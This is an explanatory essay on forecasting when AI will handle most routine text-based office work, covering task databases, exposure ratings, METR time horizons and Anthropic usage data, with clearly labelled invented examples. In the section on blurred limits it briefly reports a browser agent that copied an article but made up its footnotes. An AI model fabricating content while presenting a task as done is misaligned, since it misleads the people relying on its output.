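# When will AI do most text-based work that needs no specialist expertise or sustained attention?

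## What work is meant, and what would count as AI doing most of it?

Much office work consists of reading and writing text. A shop assistant reads a customer's e-mail about a late parcel and writes a reply. A secretary condenses a ten-page report to one page. A housing office writes to tenants about next week's repairs, a charity sorts its incoming messages by subject, and a clerk copies the details of an application into a record. Most educated adults could do any of these tasks after a short briefing, and each takes minutes, or an hour or two at most. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text, so they can attempt all of them.

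Plenty of related work falls outside this category. A phone call to an angry customer is live speech. A legal opinion is text, but writing one takes years of training. A month-long project may consist entirely of documents but still require someone to keep the work on plan for weeks. Other work looks simple but depends on knowing the office, such as which client must never get a form letter or whose approval really counts. Benjamin Todd, in a newsletter essay on AI trends, argues that most valuable work is of these harder kinds, since people in real jobs must first figure out what needs doing and then coordinate with colleagues.

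AI that could do most of this simple work would fall well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Forecasters care about the lesser milestone because AGI has no agreed definition, while anyone can ask a model to draft a letter today and look at the result. The lesser milestone also cannot arrive later than AGI, since AGI would include it, and employers pay a great many people to do such work.

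### The usual list of tasks

Judging whether AI does most of this work requires a list of the work. Forecasters mostly use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes 923 occupations in detail. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 rows in release 31.0, each describing a task such as "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance to the occupation and 3.0 on importance, and "supplemental" otherwise.

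The list is awkward to use for forecasting. Each row belongs to exactly one occupation, so answering letters appears many times in different words. Each row also counts once, no matter how many people do the task or how long they spend on it. No column shows whether a task is text-based, how long it takes or how much training it needs, so forecasters have to add those labels themselves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of how workers grade AI output, used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which an LLM might save at least a tenth of the time. That left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks in an earlier release, but the selection includes expert work and week-long work, so the class meant here is smaller.

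### Three limits, all of them blurred

The text-in, text-out rule is hard to apply in some cases. A phone call, for example, becomes text of a sort once software transcribes it. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a harder case. A writer there tried to hand parts of the job to AI, including moving a finished article from Google Docs to the group's newsletter and website, which takes about two hours and which the writer describes as boring grunt work. In February 2026 an AI agent that operates a web browser copied the main text across but made up the footnotes. The task starts and ends with the same article, but it also involves a lot of clicking, formatting and attaching images. Researchers often avoid such cases by testing only self-contained tasks, where the prompt holds all the information needed. The reply about the late parcel is self-contained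 if the prompt includes the tracking record, but not if the AI has to find it.

O*NET's *Job Zones* can serve as a scale of specialist expertise, since they group occupations by the education, experience and training they require. In the older, five-level version, dishwashers are in zone 1, bank tellers and customer service representatives in zone 2, and lawyers and surgeons in zone 5. Work without specialist expertise would be roughly zones 1 and 2. Zone 3, which includes both electricians and medical assistants, is debatable.

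The boundaries on this scale move. Rivkin and Gregory (2025), in _O*NET Job Zones in Transition_, explain that the database now has four levels because so few occupations remained in zone 1 that its maintainers merged it with zone 2. Computer systems analysts moved from zone 3 to zone 4 after the maintainers reviewed the data, according to the change log in *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. A bigger difficulty is that the zones rate whole occupations, and even lawyers write e-mails to reschedule appointments. A forecaster who counts only tasks from occupations in zones 1 and 2 would exclude those e-mails, while one who rates each task separately would have thousands to judge.

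Sustained attention is the vaguest of the three, and forecasters usually replace it with task length, the time a competent person needs for the task. Any cut-off, whether one hour or four, will separate tasks that feel similar. A long task also may not need sustained attention. Sorting five hundred messages takes a day, for example, but no message depends on the one before. Still, task length can be measured, and two well-known measures use it. One is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task that a model completes half the time. The other is the time-limited definition of AGI in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, under which a "1-month AGI" would have to outperform people at tasks such as supervising large projects.

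### What a forecast has to fix

Two forecasters who agree about the technology can still give dates years apart because they interpret the question differently. "Most" may refer to kinds of task, hours worked or wages paid. Counting kinds of task is easy with a list, but it gives a monthly task the same weight as one that fills every morning. Weighting by hours fixes this but requires estimates of how long people spend on each task, which the list does not contain. Weighting by wages brings the measure closer to economic value and gives more weight to the work of better-paid staff.

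The quality bar matters about as much. In the MIT study, workers judged 60% of AI outputs to be usable without edits, 49.7% to be at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% to be better than an average worker's. From the same outputs, a forecaster could truthfully report that AI already succeeds at most of the tasks or fails at most of them, depending on the bar.

A success rate can also be ambiguous. A rate of 80% may mean that AI always succeeds at eight out of ten kinds of task, or that it fails one time in five at every kind. In the first case, an employer who knows which eight kinds are safe can hand them over, but in the second, the employer has to read every letter AI writes to find the one in five that is wrong.

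The Epoch AI article is a good model of how to be explicit about human review. Its author forecast when AI would write a publishable article from supplied data, allowing the AI two rounds of comments from staff and requiring a result good enough that the author would want to use it. The author gave a 50% chance of this happening by about the end of 2028. Without the comments, the date would presumably be later. The author also did not expect to lose the job when AI could do the chosen tasks, since the work would shift to whatever AI still did badly.

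The definition should also include cost, which forecasters often leave out. A model may draft a letter for almost no money, but someone must connect the model to the customer records, and a firm with six employees may never find that worthwhile. Mertens and colleagues do not account for these "last-mile" costs in their success rates, and they warn that the costs may be substantial, especially for smaller firms.

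How much surrounding software a forecaster assumes makes a huge difference. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reworks a widely used set of ratings that Eloundou and colleagues made with GPT-4 in 2023. A task scores 1 if an LLM alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, δ if that saving would need extra software built around the model, and 0 if no such saving is possible. The researcher chooses δ, a weight between 0 and 1. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, and Mouchel and colleagues count its workers as "exposed" to AI if the score is above 0.5.

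A hypothetical clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score δ, and the rest on tasks that score 0. Weighted by time, the clerk's job scores 0.4 + 0.3δ. Raising δ from 0 to 0.5 raises that score from 0.40 to 0.55, which moves the clerk from not exposed to exposed even though AI has not changed. Across the whole US workforce, Mouchel and colleagues found that raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the number of exposed workers from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. With their own newer ratings, which they made with seven open models and adjusted to fit records of real AI use, the number rises from 8.6 million to 45.0 million. Eloundou and colleagues chose the now customary δ of 0.5, but no data can show that this value is right.

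### Capability and adoption

The choice between capability (what AI could do if someone set it to the work) and adoption (what people use it for) causes the most confusion. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared the two by setting the 2023 ratings against records of how people use Claude at work. According to the ratings, LLMs could speed up 90% of the tasks in office and administrative occupations and 94% in computer and mathematical ones. Actual use of Claude covered 33% of the computer and mathematical tasks, the field where people use Claude most heavily.

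The true gap between what AI can do unaided and what it does is probably smaller than 94 against 33, though it would be surprising if there were none. The ratings cover work that a person could do twice as fast with AI, which is a much weaker condition than AI doing the work alone. The usage records come from one company's products, so they exclude what people do with other models, and Anthropic gives only half weight to uses in which AI assists a person without taking over the task. Anthropic attributes the lag between capability and use to the models' limitations, legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks. One example of this lag is the drug refill task, which is rated as fully within an LLM's reach but which Anthropic has never observed Claude doing.

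Other researchers find the same ordering. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compares what AI agents can do with what people use AI for in nine occupations. It finds that capability was ahead of use, and that people worked with AI more than they left it to work alone. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) adds a stage between capability and use, called availability, in which a tool for the task already exists. It also notes that a record of use does not show that a worker relies on AI.

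A capability forecast is the easier kind to check, since anyone with a set of tasks and competent graders can do it. But readers tend to take it as a forecast about jobs. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Mertens warns that a given success rate does not mean firms can or should automate that share of tasks today. The AI in the study had all the information it needed, which it often would not have in a real office.

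### Ten tasks in an invented office

Suppose the staff of a small office spend 40 hours a week on ten text-based tasks that need no specialist expertise. Every figure in the table is invented. Success means a supervisor would use the AI's output without edits.

| Task | Hours a week | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming messages by subject | 2 | 98% |
| Correct spelling and layout in notices | 1 | 97% |
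| Copy details from applications into records | 2.5 | 96% |
| Draft payment reminders | 2 | 95% |
| Summarise reports on one page | 1.5 | 92% |
| Answer questions about prices and opening hours | 3 | 90% |
| Write up minutes from rough notes | 5 | 75% |
| Reply to complaints | 9 | 60% |
| Find out why two lists of orders disagree | 8 | 55% |
| Agree delivery dates with suppliers by e-mail | 6 | 45% |

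If AI counts as doing a task when it succeeds at least 90% of the time, it does six of the ten tasks, which is most of them. Those six take up only 12 of the 40 hours, or 30%, so AI does not do most of the work measured by hours. If a manager on double pay answers the complaints, the six tasks make up about 24% of the wage bill. At a 95% threshold, only four tasks pass, so AI does not do most of the work by tasks, hours or wages. At a 50% threshold, nine tasks pass, and they fill 34 of the 40 hours.

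Human review also changes AI's share of the work. Suppose that staff check every output, that checking takes a fifth of the time the task itself would take, and that staff redo each failure from scratch. Checking then takes 8 hours a week. Weighted by hours, AI succeeds on 68.9% of the work, and redoing the rest takes another 12.4 hours. The staff still work 20.4 hours, so AI has saved them slightly less than half their time. If they could check twice as fast, AI's share would rise to 59%.

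All these figures describe capability. If the office has so far used AI only to sort the messages and draft the reminders, adoption is 4 hours out of 40.

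## Why is task length used to measure what AI can do?

Task length can be measured, and it fits an older idea among forecasters that AI has something like a short attention span, so it can complete short tasks but loses track during long projects. The idea began as an estimate of the cost of training AI.

### From training cost to attention span

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report known as "biological anchors" that used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One input was horizon length, roughly the amount of experience a model must go through before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback at every word, so its horizon is about a second of reading, while a model that learns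 to run a firm from the yearly accounts gets feedback only once a year. In Cotra's estimates, training computation grows in proportion to the horizon, so skills with slow feedback take far more computation to train.

Cotra's horizon describes feedback during training and doesn't limit how long a finished model can work. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo used time to measure what a finished system can do. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t and the system has no time limit.

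| Time the expert has | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| One second | Answering trivia, seeing whether a sentence is grammatical |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short passage, looking up facts |
| One hour | Writing a short article, sitting an exam, giving a legal opinion, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| One day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper, summarising a book |

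Routine office writing belongs mostly in the middle two rows. So do legal opinions and medical diagnoses, because Ngo sorts tasks only by how long they take and always compares the AI with experts. Ngo also expects the first AI to reach any row to be far better than any human at tasks a hundred times shorter. On that view, an AI that just matches experts over a working day should be far better than any human at anything that takes five minutes.

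Ngo sorts by time mainly because staying coherent over a long stretch is hard. Humans still struggle with it, even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it. The longer an episode runs, the less it resembles anything in a language model's training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation, as Cotra's report said, and more calendar time, so developers collect fewer examples. Ngo adds, with little confidence, that current model designs may be badly suited to long tasks.

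Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in the comments under Ngo's essay. Ngo had guessed that t would grow tenfold about every year and a half, but Kokotajlo expected growth to be slow at first and then accelerate. He thought that once AI was really good at all tasks of about 2,000 seconds, or half an hour, it would need only a little more scaling and tuning to generalise to much longer ones, because a ten-day job might require few skills that a one-day job does not. He also thought such AI would speed up AI research.

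The disagreement leads to very different estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI. Kokotajlo put it at around 10^29 operations, and he took Cotra and others to be thinking of something like 10^36, ten million times more. He attributed the gap to how much training on long tasks each side thought necessary. He later wrote that his prediction was holding up well, since task lengths had risen and the trend was plausibly accelerating. This supports his prediction less than it seems to, because AI companies have been training models directly on multi-step work. Models may have learned to do longer tasks by practising them, with little generalisation from short ones.

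### How long tasks go wrong

"Attention span" lumps together several problems that have different remedies.

Errors compound when each step depends on the one before. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing falls to one half after 69 steps. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, that takes nearly 700 steps. Repair therefore matters as much as accuracy, and models have become better at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, a model OpenAI released in late 2024. GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its attempts, and o1 did so in only 2. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early. The two sets are not quite comparable, because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

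Long inputs cause a different problem. A model works from its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, which has to hold everything it reads and writes during a task. GPT-2, from 2019, had such a small window that the same researchers could not run it on their longer tasks and scored it zero on them. Later models can hold far more text but do not always use it well. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 a handful of real requests from their own software project, one of which asked for simple comments in ten program files. The project's maintainers did this in less than five minutes, but no model managed it in 30 attempts. The models were familiar with the tools but had trouble navigating the wider body of code. This was a tiny test on models that are now old, and it does not show whether they failed because the code was long or because it was unfamiliar.

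Splitting a long input into pieces sometimes avoids the problem. One commenter on Ngo's essay thought AI would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, because AI can easily follow a long plot. Ngo agreed that AI would soon do this passably. But an expert who spent a month on the book would trace connections across all of it, and Ngo expected it to be much longer before AI could match that expert's summary.

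A third difficulty is memory. A language model does not normally learn from one session to the next unless someone saves notes and feeds them back in, whereas an employee gradually learns how the office works. The same software requests suggest how much this familiarity matters. Skilled contractors who were new to the project took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, for example 81 minutes against 5 on one request. AI success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A model is therefore rather like a skilled worker on the first day of a job. It can answer a letter about opening hours, but it is at a disadvantage with a client who, as regular staff know, must never get a form letter.

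Long tasks also provide less training signal. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A month of working time, about 167 hours, is enough for one month-long task or about 2,000 five-minute ones. The score must also reflect how well the model did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In tests published in November 2026, models designed new AI evaluations, but the staff who would have used the evaluations found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

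That last result suggests that length is only part of the problem, because nobody needs a month to score an argument. A reply to a complaint is also short, and no program can reliably check whether it is good.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, turned Ngo's idea into a measurement. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credits both Ngo and Cotra as forerunners.

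The researchers began with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password. A task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

They then paid people to do the tasks and timed each attempt. These people had on average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and uses researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

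Dropping the failed attempts means that the recorded length of a task reflects only the people who completed it, and on the longest tasks people often failed more than half the time. The researchers calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the humans themselves, although METR was willing to pay for eight hours a task. They think this figure is artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is also very small and biased towards the researchers' own peers.

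Next, the AI attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two horizons.

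The same curve is a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 2.3 × β. This drop is the success-length slope, and it determines how much a forecaster can learn from task length. If the slope were zero, a model would do equally well on tasks of any length, and a time horizon would be meaningless.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its results, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, though people often assume it is even for each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at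 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The values so far

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for later models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
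| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. The 2025 paper found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. Among the 2024 models alone, the horizon doubled about every 143 days, and the doubling time now commonly used is around four months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in 13 months, compared with 23 months at the 207-day pace. Ngo's guess of a year and a half is between the two.

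These measurements are noisy. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them, so METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* had already criticized the shortage of tasks between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 stood, which had only 14. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite in January with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, compared with 14 in the previous suite.

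The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the Opus 4.6 figure using only tasks that had never been public, and the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks at which this model excelled. Still, there is little doubt that horizons are getting longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisited a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought it much too conservative.

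METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, so its horizons and those in the table are based on different mixes of tasks.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the mix of tasks used to measure it. In 2025 METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, but very different horizon lengths. According to a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of only one to three minutes when clicking through a website. Such a model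 may fail at an office task that requires copying text between two programs, even if it could have written the text in seconds.

### A constant chance of failure?

In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of why success falls with length. Suppose that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

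p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If errors compound at a constant rate, an AI will complete half of the tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon, a quarter of those twice as long, and so on. This model is easy to test because a single number, the 50% horizon h, determines the whole curve of success rate against task length. The 80% horizon must be 0.32 × h, and the 99% horizon must be about h/70.

If h is 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but METR reports 3 hours 6 minutes. The earlier models show a similar gap. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the formula predicts a factor of only three. Real success rates start to fall on shorter tasks than the formula predicts, and then fall more gradually.

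One explanation is that Ord's idea holds but tasks are not all alike. For example, half the tasks might be hard for the AI, with a 50% horizon of 4.4 hours, and half easy, with a 50% horizon of 132 hours. These horizons are invented to fit METR's two figures for Mythos. If each group follows Ord's formula, the mixture reproduces those figures almost to the minute.

| Success rate | Ord's formula, one group | Two invented groups | METR's type of curve |
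|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 5 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 7 min | 4 min |

GPT-5 has always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which is further evidence that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. The mismatch reflects these differences and does not show that errors fail to compound.

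Some of the mismatch is probably an artefact. METR's type of curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which brought the ratio between them much closer to Ord's. Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, and researchers' estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which is related to Ord's formula but lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. With this curve and a rough correction for the errors in task length, METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 6 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 1 hour 14 minutes. The first is still 5.5 times the second, so better measurement alone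 may not make the results fit the one-group version.

The bottom row of the table, for 99% success, matters most to an employer who wants to stop checking every letter. It is also the least certain, since the three columns agree at 50% but differ more than threefold at 99%. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result. Whichever column is most accurate, a model that completes half of all two-day jobs may be dependable only on work that takes a person a few minutes.

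### Whose hours?

A time horizon is measured in the working hours of specialists. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people who set the times had years of practice. Most educated adults could not do the one-hour data conversion in an hour, or perhaps at all. A 12-hour horizon on such tasks is therefore not equivalent to 12 hours of a clerk's work. The horizon could understate what AI can do with ordinary correspondence, which requires less technical skill. It could also overstate AI's ability there, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, unlike a muddled complaint.

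Task length is a weaker guide to difficulty for AI at the lengths that matter for office work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely changed, so a 25-minute task was hardly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, it rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

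METR's own recordings suggest a partial reason. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so much of the measured time had little to do with the difficulty of the task. Similarly, an e-mail that takes a person ten minutes to answer because the thread is long may be no harder for AI than one that takes three.

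Even in specialist work, the type of task can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates by type of task ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The gap between those two types was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths.

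In ordinary text work, task length is useful for describing long projects but doesn't distinguish well between the tasks that fill a morning. In the MIT study, where workers graded AI output, AI's success rate also fell much less steeply with task length than in METR's.

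## Does AI master work without specialist expertise first?

AI may not learn a clerk's work before a lawyer's, even though most people find the clerk's work easier. When METR introduced its time horizons in March 2025, it wrote that models outscored experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, yet could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

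METR's explanation was that AI agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. That is plausible for an assistant's week as a whole, but less so for individual tasks. Moving a meeting takes five minutes, but an assistant who does it well knows that the manager never takes calls before ten and that one board member likes to choose the time. These facts don't appear in any exam or public text.

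Agents now do some of this work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) describes agents that join the company's Slack chats and schedule meetings. Other firms were already giving Claude similar tasks a year earlier. In a sample from one week of November 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff et al., 2026) found firms using Claude to draft replies to business e-mails (0.28% of records), sort e-mails into categories (0.23%) and manage calendars and appointments (0.16%). Office and administrative tasks as a whole made up 13% of the records, about 3 percentage points more than in August.

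METR's statement therefore no longer accurately describes the tasks people give agents. But usage figures don't measure how often agents do tasks such as booking meetings correctly, and Anthropic is an unusually favourable workplace for agents because it has reshaped its work around AI. Even there, human attention is the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

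### What "expertise" lumps together

Published knowledge is what a person could learn from books and websites, such as the notice period for a tenancy or the side effects of a drug. Models have learned a vast amount of it, which helps explain their exam results. Practised skill comes from doing something many times and seeing the results. An experienced complaints handler, for example, can tell which sentence will make an angry customer angrier. Local knowledge is about one firm, its customers and its habits.

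The ratings below are rough judgements, but they show how differently the three can combine.

| Task | Published knowledge | Practised skill | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an exam question on contract law | A lot | Some | None |
| Tell a customer the opening hours | None | None | One fact |
| Calm an angry customer by e-mail | Little | A lot | Some |
| Schedule a director's week | Little | Some | A lot |
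| Advise a long-standing client on a contract | A lot | A lot | A lot |

Qualifications mostly certify published knowledge and some practised skill. People keep both when they change employers, but they have to learn the new workplace's local knowledge. A receptionist with ten years in the job may have far more local knowledge than a newly hired lawyer, so work that needs no specialist expertise can still be hard for an outsider. AI usually starts without this knowledge, as did the contractors in METR's test on its own software requests.

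A survey of about 9,700 Claude users (Anthropic, June 2026) is consistent with this. People with at least 15 years of work experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks alone than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that depends on judgement and awareness of context. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have built up tacit or context-specific expertise that is hard for AI to mimic.

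The survey can't separate practised skill from local knowledge, and senior people may have different tasks. The sample is also unusual. It excludes infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics. But Wilmers and colleagues report a compatible shift in hiring at Anthropic, where hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical knowledge of a field.

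### Training time as a measure of difficulty

In the comments under Ngo's essay, the reader who expected AI to soon summarise a 10,000-page book also proposed an alternative to task length, taken from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. To separate demanding work from shallow work, Newport asks how many months it would take to train a bright recent graduate with no background in the field to do the task. The commenter adapted this question to language models by replacing the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet.

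This substitution changes the ranking a great deal. A graduate might need years of training to answer questions about tax law, while someone who had read everything published on it would need far less. Neither would have a head start in understanding a machine unlike anything described online. The commenter argued that a person who spent weeks taking such a machine apart could then answer, within a second, questions that an LLM could not answer at all. The commenter had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and after a month or two of puzzling over it could immediately list what a weaker laser would change.

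Ngo replied with three tasks that a graduate could do without training but the AI of 2023 could not: playing a long video game to the end, reading and summarising a whole book, and spending a month planning an event. He also thought that task length already covered the lidar case, because a month of original research on lidar is a one-month task and so requires a one-month AGI. He argued that it would be unfair to quiz an AI on the particular questions an expert had just spent a month studying, since GPT-4 probably knew things about lidar in general that the expert did not.

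The commenter suggested having a leading physicist pose and answer a question about string theory that no AI could answer. Ngo replied that an AI could pose a question that no human could answer in one second. The commenter objected that the one-second limit made this a different kind of test, because if GPT-4 could not answer a question in five minutes, it probably still could not after a thousand years. Ngo's argument, however, was specifically about comparing AI with humans under a time limit.

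Ngo's counterexamples show that training time fails as a general measure, but all three are long tasks. They are weak evidence about tasks of an hour or two, where length is a poor guide anyway. His complaint about fairness makes sense if the aim is to define general intelligence, but it matters much less to an employer comparing the AI with a clerk who already knows the customers.

Newport's original question barely helps rank routine office tasks, because a graduate could learn almost any of them in a day. The commenter's version is more informative because a person who has read the internet already has the published knowledge, so the remaining training time reflects practised skill and local knowledge. By that measure, a textbook question in tax law may be easier for AI than scheduling a director's week. This reverses the usual assumption and roughly matches what METR described in 2025.

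How long this reversal lasts depends partly on whether people can write the local knowledge down. The commenter doubted that a model could use its context window to make up for what it had not learned in training, and pointed out that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. This is persuasive for the lidar, whose designer had to build a new set of concepts. Much of what a new clerk learns is simpler, such as names, exceptions and who approves what. A few pages of notes might cover most of it, and a model can read them in seconds. But in many offices nobody has written those notes, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

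### Success rates by schooling and length

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, allows a rough test of whether expert work is harder for AI. For the January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues sampled a million conversations from the chat site Claude.ai and a million records from the API, which firms use to build Claude into their own software.

Claude then answered a fixed set of questions about each transcript. It estimated the years of schooling needed to understand the user's prompt and how long the task would take a person without AI, and judged whether the task had succeeded. The researchers matched the transcripts to O*NET tasks and compared average success rates across those tasks.

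| Where people used Claude | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Less than a high-school education | 70% |
| Claude.ai | College level | 66% |
| API | Under an hour of human time | About 60% |
| API | Five hours or more of human time | About 45% |

The least demanding tasks include answering basic questions about products, and college-level tasks include developing an analysis plan. The gap of four percentage points between the two levels is surprisingly small if expertise is what makes work hard for AI. The gap between short and long tasks is nearly four times as wide, or a little over three times in log-odds. This comparison is rough, because the schooling figures come from the chat site and the length figures from the API.

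Task length also matters much less on the chat site. On the fitted lines, API success falls to 50% for tasks of 3.5 hours, while Claude.ai success would fall to 50% at about 19 hours. METR's 50% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, was 2 hours. Anthropic explains in its summary that people in a chat can split a job into steps and correct Claude along the way. Each API record in the sample contains only one prompt and one response, so it can't capture these steps and corrections.

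Some narrower comparisons seem to give more support to the assumption that AI masters simple work first. Claude judged 78% of conversations about managing everyday life successful, compared with 61% of those about software development. The prompts needed about 9 years of schooling in the first group and 14 in the second. But the software tasks would also have taken a person almost twice as long, and failure is easier to spot in a program that doesn't run than in a mediocre packing list.

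### Can Claude grade its own work?

The schooling measure applies to the prompt, which can be much simpler than the task. A ten-year-old could understand "reply to this complaint" without being able to write a good reply. Across occupations, the measure does rise with the share of workers who have a bachelor's degree, so it is related to expertise, but a forecaster can learn little from it about practised skill or local knowledge.

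A more serious weakness of the success ratings is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them and had also written most of the answers. Appel and colleagues compared the ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of chats in which users had given feedback, and used internal and artificial data to check the API ratings. They claim only that the measures point in the right direction and say they may differ from human ratings, so the support for a four-point gap is weak.

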